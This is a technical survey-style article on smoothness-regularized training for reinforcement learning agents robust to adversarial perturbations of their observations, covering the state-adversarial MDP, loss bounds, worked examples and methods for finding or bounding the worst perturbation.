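# Smoothness-regularized policy optimization for robust reinforcement learning

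## What problem is smoothness regularization meant to solve?

Smoothness-regularized policy optimization is a group of methods for training reinforcement learning agents to behave almost the same way when their observations change slightly. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network determines the agent's actions, and such networks can be very sensitive to their input. A small sensor error, or a small change chosen by an attacker, can turn a good action into a bad one, and this can happen at every time step. Smoothness regularization adds a smoothness penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows with the largest change in behaviour that a small disturbance of the observation can cause.

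Much of the current work builds on *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which modeled the problem mathematically and added a smoothness penalty to three widely used training algorithms.

### Basic terms

At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state s, and picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This is called a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

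The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some point onward. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The goal of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π). The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

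Researchers usually report an agent's return, which is its total reward over one episode, such as one game or one attempt at walking. Clean return, which many papers call natural reward, is the return when nothing perturbs the agent's observations. Attacked return is the return when a particular attack perturbs them.

### Three training algorithms

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes the screen of a video game as input and outputs a Q-value for each possible action. Except when exploring, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. For each transition drawn at random from stored experience, training moves the Q-value of the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted highest Q-value of the next state.

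DQN needs a short list of actions, between 4 and 18 in those games. A robot arm with seven joints has 2,187 possible actions even if each joint has only three settings. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) for such cases. DDPG uses one network (the actor) to output a single continuous action and another (the critic) to estimate that action's Q-value. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

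Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a policy that draws its actions from a probability distribution. In continuous tasks, this is typically a Gaussian whose mean is output by a neural network. After each batch of experience, PPO makes actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It also uses clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow range such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports an average score on seven simulated robot tasks of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1.

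PPO's clipping limits how much an update changes the policy in a given state. This is easy to confuse with smoothness, but clipping does not restrict how much the trained policy differs between two neighbouring states, and attacks on the observations exploit that difference.

### The state-adversarial decision process

If a car plans its route from a satellite position that is slightly off, a plan that would be safe at the measured position may drive the car into a wall, because the error doesn't change where the car actually is. Zhang and colleagues use this example to introduce the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

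An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP plus an adversary ν. When the true state is s, the agent sees ν(s) and draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the next state and the reward still depend on s and the action. The adversary must choose ν(s) from a set B(s), called the perturbation ball. Without this limit, the observations could become meaningless and the problem trivial. B(s) usually contains all points within ε of s in each coordinate. For Atari games, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 on pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image. For Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, they normalized the coordinates to make positions and speeds comparable, then set ε to 0.075.

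The adversary can represent a person or the worst measurement error a sensor might produce. In the formal analysis, ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The usual model of imperfect observation, the partially observable MDP, does not cover this case because it assigns fixed probabilities to the possible observations, whereas the adversary picks the one that hurts the agent most.

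In other kinds of robust reinforcement learning, the agent sees the true state and the disturbance enters elsewhere. With perturbed dynamics, the environment responds differently than in training, for example because a robot is heavier or a floor more slippery. With perturbed actions, something alters the agent's chosen action before it takes effect. In two-player Markov games, the opponent's moves change the state directly. Smoothness penalties address errors in the observation and do not automatically protect against these other disturbances.

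An example in the appendix of the same paper, with three states and two actions, shows how much an adversary can reduce a policy's return. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, action 1 earns it in the other two, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. With γ = 0.99, the policy that picks the rewarded action in every state has a clean return of 100. If the adversary shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when it is in the second or third, the agent always picks the wrong action and its return drops to 0. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns 50 with or without the adversary, because its behaviour does not depend on what it observes. This policy is perfectly smooth but earns only half the optimal clean return, and every method in this field has to manage this trade-off between smoothness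 and performance.

### Measuring how much behaviour changes

To penalize a change in behaviour one has to put a number on it. Three measures recur in this literature.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a policy turns left with probability 0.7 for one observation and 0.5 for a neighbouring one, and turns right otherwise, the distance between its two action distributions is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

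KL divergence is the average, taken under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For the same pair it is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.087, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. Researchers use it because it has a simple formula for Gaussian policies, where total variation is awkward to compute, and because total variation never exceeds the square root of half the divergence. Here that bound is 0.203, just above the true value of 0.2.

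The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If a policy network has a Lipschitz constant of 3, a shift of 0.075 in its input can move its output by at most 0.225. A local constant holds only near one input and can be much smaller than the global constant, which holds for all inputs.

### How badly an ordinary agent can fail

In the Atari game Pong, the best possible score is 21 and the worst is −21. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent that scored 21 in every test game. They then attacked it by altering the pixels it saw, changing each by at most 1/255 in total. The attack altered the image in ten small steps, each time computing how to change every pixel to weaken the network's preferred action. The agent's score fell to −21. In Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road, the same attack cut the score from 34 to 0.

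Random noise does far less damage than an attack of the same size. On Hopper, a plain PPO agent's return fell from 3,168 without perturbations to 2,915 with random ones, and to 734 under the strongest of five attacks. A test with random noise would have made this agent look fairly robust, because only a few of the perturbations inside the ball do severe damage. This is also why the penalty is based on the largest change inside the ball rather than the average one. The attacks assume an opponent who can read the network's parameters, so they measure a worst case rather than the likely effect of an everyday sensor fault.

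### Why training on attacked observations disappointed

Adversarial training, which attacks a model during training so that it learns from the attacked inputs, was an obvious remedy to borrow from image classification. Early attempts to use it in reinforcement learning worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper, attacking them at either half or all of the training steps, and then tested them with and without attacks.

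| Hopper agent | Clean return | Return under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,168 | 734 |
| PPO, half of the steps attacked | 174 | 42 |
| PPO, all steps attacked | 6 | 4 |

Training under attack left the agent unable to hop and no more robust. In Pong, training a DQN agent with half of its frames under attack lowered its score from 21 to 10 in games without attacks, and the agent still lost every attacked game by 21 points.

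Part of the reason is that a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect the data it learns from. An agent that misreads an attacked observation takes a bad action, ends up in a worse state, and is attacked again there, whereas an image classifier that mislabels an attacked input still gets the correct label and can learn from it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which overly aggressive attacks can make the task effectively unsolvable, so the learning signal collapses, while overly weak attacks do not produce meaningful robustness.

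The 2020 figures probably overstate the case, however. PPO does not learn Q-values, so the training attack looked for the observation that the agent's own value estimate rated lowest. Zhang and colleagues point out that an observation that looks like a bad situation does not necessarily provoke a bad action in the true situation. This attack only reduced the plain Hopper agent's return to 1,799, so the agents trained with it had faced a rather poorly targeted attack.

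More recent results with stronger adversaries are better, but performance without an attack still suffers. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary policy optimization with training against the strongest adversary they could construct. On Hopper, the lowest return under attack rose from 79 to 1,001, but the return without an attack fell from 3,081 to 2,101. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the return without an attack fell by 72%. They argue that a strong adversary reshapes the optimization problem, creating many robust but low-return policies where the gradient vanishes and gradient-based training gets stuck. Training against a strong adversary can therefore work, but the loss in ordinary performance would be too large for many applications.

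### The shared form of the remedy

Smoothness regularization leaves the agent's experience alone. The agent can act on true observations throughout training, so the rewards it learns from remain those of the original task. The effect of a perturbation enters only through an extra term, which the training algorithm computes on the side for each state the agent has visited. Written for a policy with random actions, the objective is to maximize

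J(π) − κ · average over visited states s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)) ]

where D is a measure of change such as KL divergence, and the penalty weight κ sets how much smoothness counts against expected return. The search for the worst ŝ is the inner maximization. For DDPG the penalty uses the distance between two actions, and for DQN it concerns whether the preferred action keeps the highest Q-value. The justification is a theorem by Zhang and colleagues: the return that the worst adversary can take away is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance inside any ball.

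Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a wider family of methods with the same structure, an ordinary training loss plus a weighted robustness term. They distinguish these from attack-driven methods, which train on perturbed trajectories and typically need extra experience to train the attacker. Regularization doesn't need that extra experience and is generally more sample efficient.

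In the three-state example, the policy that is right everywhere earns 100, but its action flips completely somewhere inside every ball, a total variation distance of 1. The coin-tossing policy earns 50 with a distance of 0. Their objective values are therefore 100 − κ and 50, so the coin-tossing policy scores higher once κ exceeds 50. Training with too large a weight rewards the agent for ignoring what it observes, though the agent remains exposed if the weight is too small. Andam and colleagues count this weight among the most important settings in robust training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which applies smoothness regularization to agents that must avoid each other on a map, trains the policy on clean inputs before adding the smoothness constraint, because the policy would otherwise lose the task signal.

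A more basic objection appears in the NeurIPS (2020) reviews of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, where a referee asked what happens when a good policy has to change sharply within a small neighbourhood, as when a car must pass an obstacle on one side or the other. Penalizing every change would then harm clean performance. How often this occurs depends on the task and on the size ε of the perturbation ball. Li and colleagues use a version of the SA-MDP in which the ball contains only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that assumption, one policy is optimal with and without the adversary, so any loss of clean return comes from the training procedure and not from the goal itself. The assumption becomes harder to defend as ε grows.

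### Two origins

One of the two origins of work on smooth policies is the defence against attacks described above, which borrowed from supervised learning. Another referee noted that the penalty of Zhang and colleagues is the same as virtual adversarial training, a smoothing technique for classifiers; the 2020 paper added the argument for using it in sequential decisions. The distinction between defence and other aims was unclear from the start. Smooth Regularized RL (SR2L), also from 2020, penalizes the divergence between policy outputs at neighbouring states. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) lists it among the defences against attack, but in 2020 Zhang and colleagues described its aim as better generalization.

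The other use of smoothness regularization is in robot control, where it is meant to make motion steadier. *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026) traces this work to conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS), which penalizes differences between consecutive actions and made training more stable and improved transfer from simulation to real robots. Later work penalized the gradient of the policy with respect to the state, which makes the policy less sensitive to observation noise. Here too, excessive smoothing leaves a policy less able to express the behaviour a task needs.

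Control researchers distinguish temporal smoothness, meaning similar actions at successive time steps, from spatial smoothness, meaning similar actions for similar states. According to *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), temporal smoothness is the property directly related to oscillating actions when observations are free of noise. With noisy observations, a controller also needs spatial smoothness, because otherwise each random shift in the observation shifts the action. The penalty against attacks also enforces spatial smoothness, but a control engineer usually plans for typical noise, while the SA-MDP assumes the worst observation in the ball.

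## How much return can a smooth policy lose when its observations are perturbed?

The theoretical case for the smoothness penalty rests on a bound on lost return that Zhang and colleagues proved for the SA-MDP. It involves two values for each state. V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s when nothing perturbs its observations, and Ṽ(s) is its expected return from s under the most damaging adversary. The smoothness of the policy enters through a single number δ, the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s). According to their Theorem 5, every state satisfies

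V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · δ, where α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

and max|R| is the largest absolute reward that the environment can give in one step. Since α does not depend on the policy, training can tighten this bound only by reducing δ, which is the purpose of the smoothness penalty.

### The attacked agent as a second policy

An attacked agent in state s observes ν(s) and draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). An agent that sees s but follows the policy π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)) chooses actions with the same probabilities and so has the same expected return. Attacking the observations is therefore equivalent to replacing π with π′ in an ordinary MDP. To bound the loss from the attack, we can bound the difference in return between two policies whose action distributions differ by at most δ in each state.

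Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already bounded this difference for another purpose. They wanted to guarantee that a training update would not make an agent much worse or violate a safety constraint, so their two policies were the agent before and after the update. Applied to the clean and the attacked agent, their result gives a loss with two parts:

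J(π) − J(π′) ≤ 2 · max|R| · δ/(1 − γ) + 2γ · max|R| · δ/(1 − γ)²

The part with the single factor 1/(1 − γ) is reward lost in states that the clean agent would have visited anyway. In each of these states, the attack can shift a probability of at most δ from one action to another, and the rewards of two actions differ by at most 2·max|R|. Summing this loss over all time steps, with discounting, gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The other part is reward lost because a wrong action can take the agent to a state it would not otherwise have reached. In the worst case, the agent earns the lowest possible reward from then on, which introduces a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

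Together the two parts come to 2·max|R|·δ/(1 − γ)². The published α is slightly smaller because Zhang and colleagues left out the division by 1 − γ in the first part. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 in size, α is 19,802 instead of 20,000. A shorter argument in *SAJA* (2025), a paper on attacks against teams of agents, also gives the larger bound. At one step, the attack reduces the immediate reward by at most 2·max|R|·δ and the discounted value of the next state by at most 2γ·max|R|·δ/(1 − γ). The same loss can occur at every later step, discounted by γ each time, so the total is at most 2·max|R|·δ/(1 − γ)².

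A simple task shows that no smaller constant would hold in general. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes the safe action, while the other action leads into a trap where the reward is -1 at every step forever. Without an attack, the agent always takes the safe action and earns a return of 100. If an attack raises the probability of the wrong action from 0 to 0.001, the agent loses 18.2 on average, close to the corrected bound of 20. With a probability of 0.00001, it loses 0.1998, slightly more than the bound of 0.1980 given by the published constant. The 1% error in α hardly matters in practice. α is so large because the bound has to hold for every task, including those where one mistake lowers the reward at every later step.

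### How smooth is smooth enough?

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound, 20,000·δ, exceeds 200 when δ is above 0.01, and so adds no information there. In general, the bound is informative only when δ is below 1 − γ, a threshold that falls as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

| Discount factor γ | Bound on lost return | Largest possible loss | Informative only if δ is below | Corresponding shift in the mean of a Gaussian policy |
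|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 · δ | 20 | 0.1 | 0.25 standard deviations |
| 0.99 | 20,000 · δ | 200 | 0.01 | 0.025 standard deviations |
| 0.999 | 2,000,000 · δ | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.0025 standard deviations |

The last column uses an approximation for the total variation distance between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ. When their means differ by a small amount m, the distance is about m/(σ√(2π)), or roughly 0.4·m/σ.

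These are severe limits for a working controller. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, trained PPO agents with σ fixed at 0.1 and, on Hopper, a perturbation size ε of 0.075. For the bound to be informative at γ = 0.99, perturbations up to that size could move the mean action by only 0.0025. Even if the adversary could alter just one coordinate of the observation, the mean action would have to change by less than 0.034 per unit of change in that coordinate. A controller that keeps a one-legged robot upright presumably has to react more strongly than that. If the mean action changed by 0.5 per unit, δ would be about 0.15 and the bound about 3,000, or fifteen times the largest possible loss.

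The bound is even looser for deterministic policies. If a DQN agent's preferred action changes anywhere inside the ball around a state, the distance at that state is 1, and one such state makes δ equal to 1. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, such as DDPG's, any change in the action gives a distance of 1. The theorem is a good reason to prefer smoother policies, but it gives no useful guarantee for the kinds of agents researchers train in practice.

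### Changes that cost nothing

A sharper bound takes into account how much a wrong action costs in each state. It starts from an exact identity, the performance difference lemma, which Achiam and colleagues also use:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · average over states s that π′ visits of Σₐ π′(a|s) · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Here Q and V are the value functions of the clean policy π, and discounting gives later states less weight in the average. At each state the attacked agent visits, the identity compares the value of the agent's action with the value of following the clean policy from there.

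V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) under π, so the sum equals Σₐ [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] · Q(s, a). The differences in brackets add up to zero, because the attack takes probability away from some actions and gives the same amount to others. This amount is the total variation distance between π and π′ in state s. At worst, all of it moves from the action with the highest Q-value to the action with the lowest. Let D(s) be the largest distance inside B(s), and let W(s), the Q-spread, be the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in s. Then

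V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · max over s of [D(s) · W(s)]

for every starting state s₀. Since W(s) can never exceed 2·max|R|/(1 − γ), the corrected form of Theorem 5 follows at once. The gain comes from tasks where W(s) is much smaller than this. If the distance is 0.05 and the Q-spread is 3 in every state, the loss is at most 100 × 0.05 × 3 = 15. The bound from Theorem 5 would be about 1,000.

The formula also shows that smoothness is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Where all actions are equally good, W(s) is zero and the policy can switch abruptly between them without losing return. The exact sum shows that switching between two equally good actions loses nothing even if a third action is terrible. For the car that must pass an obstacle on one side or the other, a small error in its measured position may change which side it chooses. This change is harmless while the obstacle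 is far away but causes a crash when it is close. An unweighted penalty is the same in both cases, which motivates weighting the penalty by lost value.

The Q-spread bound also has practical limits. Nobody knows the true Q-values of a trained agent, and the network's estimates can be wrong. For a Gaussian policy, W(s) also includes extreme actions that the policy would almost never take, so the product can still be far above the actual loss.

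One way to avoid individual Q-values is to use the range of V, meaning the difference in value between the best and the worst state. A Q-value is an immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so W(s) is at most 2·max|R| + γ · (range of V). Substituting this gives the bound that Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved directly:

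loss ≤ δ/(1 − γ) · [2 · max|R| + γ · (range of V)]

If V has a range of 20, rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2,180·δ, about a ninth of the bound in the corrected Theorem 5. Ying and colleagues show that the range of V also limits the loss when the environment's dynamics change. Their method trains PPO under a constraint on the average return of its worst episodes, which should raise the value of the worst states.

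A value function can also have a small range because the policy does badly from every state. Ying and colleagues found that two older algorithms, vanilla policy gradient and PG-CMDP, stayed robust to noisy observations, which they attribute to the small range of the algorithms' value functions. But vanilla policy gradient's return was only 888 on Hopper and 13 on Ant, a four-legged robot, compared with 2,726 and 3,372 for PPO.

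### Three states, two actions

We can check all these bounds exactly on a small example by Zhang and colleagues, in which a coin-tossing policy withstands an attack that ruins the best ordinary policy. The transitions printed in their appendix conflict with the rewards, but the values they report imply the following rules. In state 1, action 2 is rewarded and leads to state 2, while action 1 leaves the agent in state 1. In states 2 and 3, action 1 is rewarded and leaves the agent where it is, while action 2 moves it from state 2 to state 3, or from state 3 to state 1.

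For the best ordinary policy, whose return falls from 100 to 0 under attack, δ is 1 and Theorem 5 limits the loss to 19,802. The clean value is 100 in every state, so the range of V is zero and the bound by Ying and colleagues is 200. A wrong action has a Q-value of 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99 instead of 100, so the Q-spread is 1. The sharper bound is therefore 100, which equals the actual loss. The clean policy can still earn 100 after a mistake, so mistakes do not compound as they do in the trap.

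Policies between the two extremes give up some clean return to earn more under attack. For example, a policy that takes the rewarded action with probability 0.6 in every state earns 60 without perturbation. The adversary can lower that probability to 0.4, which reduces the return to 40. The distance between the two action distributions is 0.2 and the Q-spread is still 1, so the sharper bound is 20, which again equals the actual loss.

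This problem is small enough that we can compute the attacked value of any policy by iteration. The algorithm starts with a value of zero for every state. In each round, it computes each state's expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state for every observation the adversary could show, and keeps the lowest result. Zhang and colleagues prove that these values converge to the policy's value under the strongest adversary, with the largest error shrinking by at least a factor of γ each round. The results for five policies follow.

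| Policy | Attacked return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded action in every state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Each action with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Six of the eight deterministic policies take different actions in different states, so the adversary can always provoke the wrong action and they earn nothing. The other two always take the same action. If the agent starts in state 1, the best deterministic policy earns 33.7, while choosing actions by a fair coin flip earns 50. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, for any random policy there is a deterministic one that is at least as good in every state. Randomizing helps against an adversary because it limits how reliably a false observation can trigger the wrong action.

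Smoothness limits how far an agent's return can fall below its clean return, but it does not raise the clean return. The last four policies in the table are all perfectly smooth (δ = 0) and lose nothing to the attack, yet their returns range from 0 to 100. The policy that chooses actions by flipping a biased coin does better in every state than the one that flips a fair coin.

The table also shows why some SA-MDPs have no optimal policy, meaning one that is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as always taking action 1 does, so it would have to take action 1 with certainty in both. It would also have to earn more than 0 from state 1, so it would have to take action 2 there with some probability. But then the adversary can show state 1 whenever the agent is in state 2 or 3, and the agent will sometimes take action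 2 and earn less than 100.

Training can still have a well-defined goal despite this result, because training algorithms usually maximize the return averaged over the starting states, and in a finite problem like this one some policy is best by that measure. Which policy is best depends on where the agent is likely to start, since always taking action 1 is optimal from state 2 but worthless from state 1. The conflict disappears if perturbations never change the best action, and *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that exceptions to this are rare in complex tasks.

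### From the theorem to a training penalty

Theorem 5 uses the largest distance over all states, including states that no agent ever reaches, while the penalty sums the largest distance in the ball around each state in sampled trajectories. The guarantee still holds because the bound by Achiam and colleagues needs only an average over the states that the clean policy visits. An attack can push the agent into unfamiliar states where its policy is not smooth, but the agent must first take a changed action in a familiar state, and the bound already allows for complete failure after that. Pedley and colleagues state that the expected loss is at most α times the average, over visited states, of the largest distance in the ball.

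For a DQN agent, this average is the share of visited states in which some allowed observation changes the preferred action. At γ = 0.99, it has to stay below 1% for the bound to be informative, which is demanding but measurable in principle. The average version of the bound still requires the right distribution of states, but training uses a limited sample, and DQN and DDPG draw theirs from stored experience that earlier versions of the agent collected.

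The penalty for PPO also uses KL divergence in place of total variation. Achiam and colleagues show that the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) restates Theorem 5 in terms of √KL, with the same dependence on γ. At γ = 0.99, the corrected bound is informative only when the average KL divergence is below 0.0002, which reduces the permitted shift of a Gaussian mean from 0.025 to 0.020 standard deviations.

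Because the bound scales with the square root of the divergence, reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 lowers the bound only by a factor of 10. The penalty is proportional to the divergence, so it falls by the full factor of 100 and has little effect on the policy long before the bound becomes small. The theory also does not determine the penalty weight κ. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues chose κ from six values between 0.003 and 1, while α would be in the thousands. The size of the penalty is also uncertain, because a search that misses the worst observation in a ball underestimates the distance there.

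More recent work also estimates the distance state by state. Pedley and colleagues bound it through the slope of the policy network at s, meaning the largest rate at which its output changes with the input. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ and a perturbation of length ε,

distance at s ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) · [slope at s · ε + ½ · β · ε²]

where β limits how quickly the slope itself changes nearby. A policy that is steep in a few states and flat elsewhere gets credit for the flat ones, which a global Lipschitz constant cannot provide. The formula requires the slope to vary smoothly. Networks with ReLU units, whose slope jumps at certain inputs, do not meet this condition everywhere.

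The same paper also shows that a smaller bound on the loss does not guarantee a higher return under attack. Pedley and colleagues prove that pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, can never increase a bound based on the sizes of the weights. In their experiments on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, pruning at first raised the return under attack, but the return collapsed once they had removed more than half of the weights. The theorem concerns only the gap between the returns with and without an attack, and heavy pruning can narrow that gap by making the policy perform badly even when it is not attacked.

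Assuming that the adversary looks only at the current state does not weaken the attack against a fixed policy without memory. The adversary's choice of which observation to show is an ordinary MDP: the state is the true state, the actions are the observations in B(s), and the reward is the negative of the agent's. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic rule that depends only on the current state, so the adversary gains nothing by remembering the past. The argument does not apply in this form to an agent that combines several past observations, because each false observation can also influence later actions. An adversary that plans whole sequences may then do more damage than one that considers only the current state.

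## How is the worst perturbation found or bounded during training?

The smoothness penalty makes training a min-max problem. At each visited state s, the inner maximization must find the observation ŝ in B(s) that changes behaviour the most, as measured by R(ŝ), before the outer minimization can adjust the network to reduce that change. For a PPO agent whose standard deviation σ is the same in every state, R(ŝ) is half the squared distance between the mean actions μ(ŝ) and μ(s), divided by σ².

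Trying every observation is impractical. A Hopper observation has 11 coordinates, so testing ten values of each would mean 100 billion candidates for a single state. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* that calculating the exact maximum is usually intractable too. Practical methods therefore either use gradients to search for a bad observation, which may underestimate the worst change, or compute an upper bound on the change over all observations in the ball, which may overestimate it.

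### Why gradient ascent gets stuck at the true state

Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the observation in the direction that increases R fastest. If the search started at the true state, it would stay there, because R is zero at that point and never negative, so the point is a minimum where the gradient is zero.

Suppose the mean action is μ(s) = 3s and σ = 1. Then R(ŝ) = 4.5(ŝ − s)², with slope 9(ŝ − s). The slope is zero at ŝ = s, even though the policy is sensitive to its input. At a distance of 0.001 from s, the slope has magnitude 0.009 and points away from s, so a tiny initial perturbation is enough to start the search.

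The problem also affects non-Gaussian policies. Li and colleagues expand the KL divergence for a small perturbation d and find no term proportional to d, because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The divergence is approximately ½ · dᵀFd, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how strongly the action probabilities change in each direction. This curvature could guide the first step, but Zhang and colleagues rejected second-order methods because they required too much computation. For DDPG, the penalty is the distance between two actions rather than its square, so it has a kink at the true state and no well-defined gradient there.

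### Searching with noise

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step:

ŝ(k+1) = proj[ ŝ(k) + η · ∇R(ŝ(k)) + √(2ηT) · ξ ]

Here η is the step size, T is a temperature that sets the amount of noise, ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and proj moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. For each state in the batch, the procedure is:

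1. Start at the true state, ŝ(0) = s.
2. Compute the gradient of R with respect to the observation, holding the network fixed. In the first round it is zero.
3. Add the noise, move the observation and apply proj.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of rounds is complete.
5. Insert the final observation into the penalty and update the network, treating that observation as a constant.

The formula in Zhang and colleagues' appendix has a minus sign before the gradient, which would minimize the change in the policy instead of maximizing it. It also treats the noise setting of 0.00001 as an inverse temperature. With Hopper's step size of 0.0075, the noise would then be about 39 per coordinate in a ball of radius 0.075, so every step would land in a random corner of that ball. If the setting is the temperature itself, as in the paper's hyperparameter list, the noise is about 0.0004,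 which is enough to move off the starting point without overwhelming the gradient.

When the same authors use SGLD to attack a finished agent, they add noise to the gradient, keep only the sign of each coordinate, and move every coordinate by the same amount. Ten such steps of ε/10 can reach the edge of the ball but never cross it. The first step is random, and a coordinate that starts in the wrong direction can get no further than 0.8ε in the right one. The search can therefore slightly underestimate the worst change, even for a nearly linear policy.

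### Searching in the DQN case

A DQN agent changes its action when another action's Q-value exceeds that of the preferred action a\*. The search therefore maximizes the highest Q-value among the other actions minus Q(ŝ, a\*), where ŝ is the perturbed state. If the preferred action has a Q-value of 5.0 at the true state and the runner-up has 4.8, this difference starts at −0.2, and the action changes once the difference becomes positive.

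This gap compares two outputs for the same observation, so its gradient at the true state is generally not zero and the search needs no noise. The search uses projected gradient ascent, usually called projected gradient descent (PGD) even when it maximizes. Each step shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that widens the gap, then moves any pixel outside the ball back to its edge. With ε = 1/255 and ten steps of ε/10, each pixel moves by 1/2550 per step.

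### What a search can miss

Both searches return the change at one observation, which is a lower bound on the worst change in the ball. The true maximum may be at an observation the search did not evaluate.

In a one-dimensional example with s = 0 and ε = 1, the mean action is 0.1 · ŝ, except that below ŝ = −0.8 it falls steeply, reaching −2 at ŝ = −1. Ten sign steps of 0.1 end at ŝ = 1 if the first goes right, changing the action by 0.1, and at ŝ = −1 if it goes left, changing the action by 2. If the noise matters only in the first step, the random direction of that step determines whether the penalty uses a squared action change of 0.01 or 4. Restarting from several points would make the search less likely to miss the larger change, but each restart takes as much computation as the original search.

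Training reduces the change only at the observations the search finds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the value found can be far below the true maximum, and that minimizing that value does not guarantee a smaller maximum.

### Bounding the change with a convex relaxation

A convex relaxation gives an upper bound instead. A neural network alternates between linear steps, which multiply by weights and add constants, and activation functions such as ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Only the activation functions are hard to optimize over, so the relaxation replaces each exact relation h = ReLU(z) with a convex region that contains it. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, the pair (z, h) may be anywhere in the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

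The enlarged problem includes everything the real network can do, plus some combinations it cannot produce, so its maximum is at least as large as the true one. Training minimizes this upper bound. If the bound on the change in a given state falls to 0.1, no observation in the ball can change the behaviour there by more than 0.1. The same calculation can later certify a trained agent.

A small upper bound forces the original penalty to be small, but the network with the smallest bound need not have the smallest penalty. Zhang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that minimizing the bound guarantees that the penalty is minimized.

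### Intervals and lines

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least compute of the bounding methods. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, which takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary forward pass. At a linear layer, IBP passes the midpoint of each interval through the weights as usual and multiplies the half-width by their absolute values. It then applies ReLU to the lower and upper limits separately.

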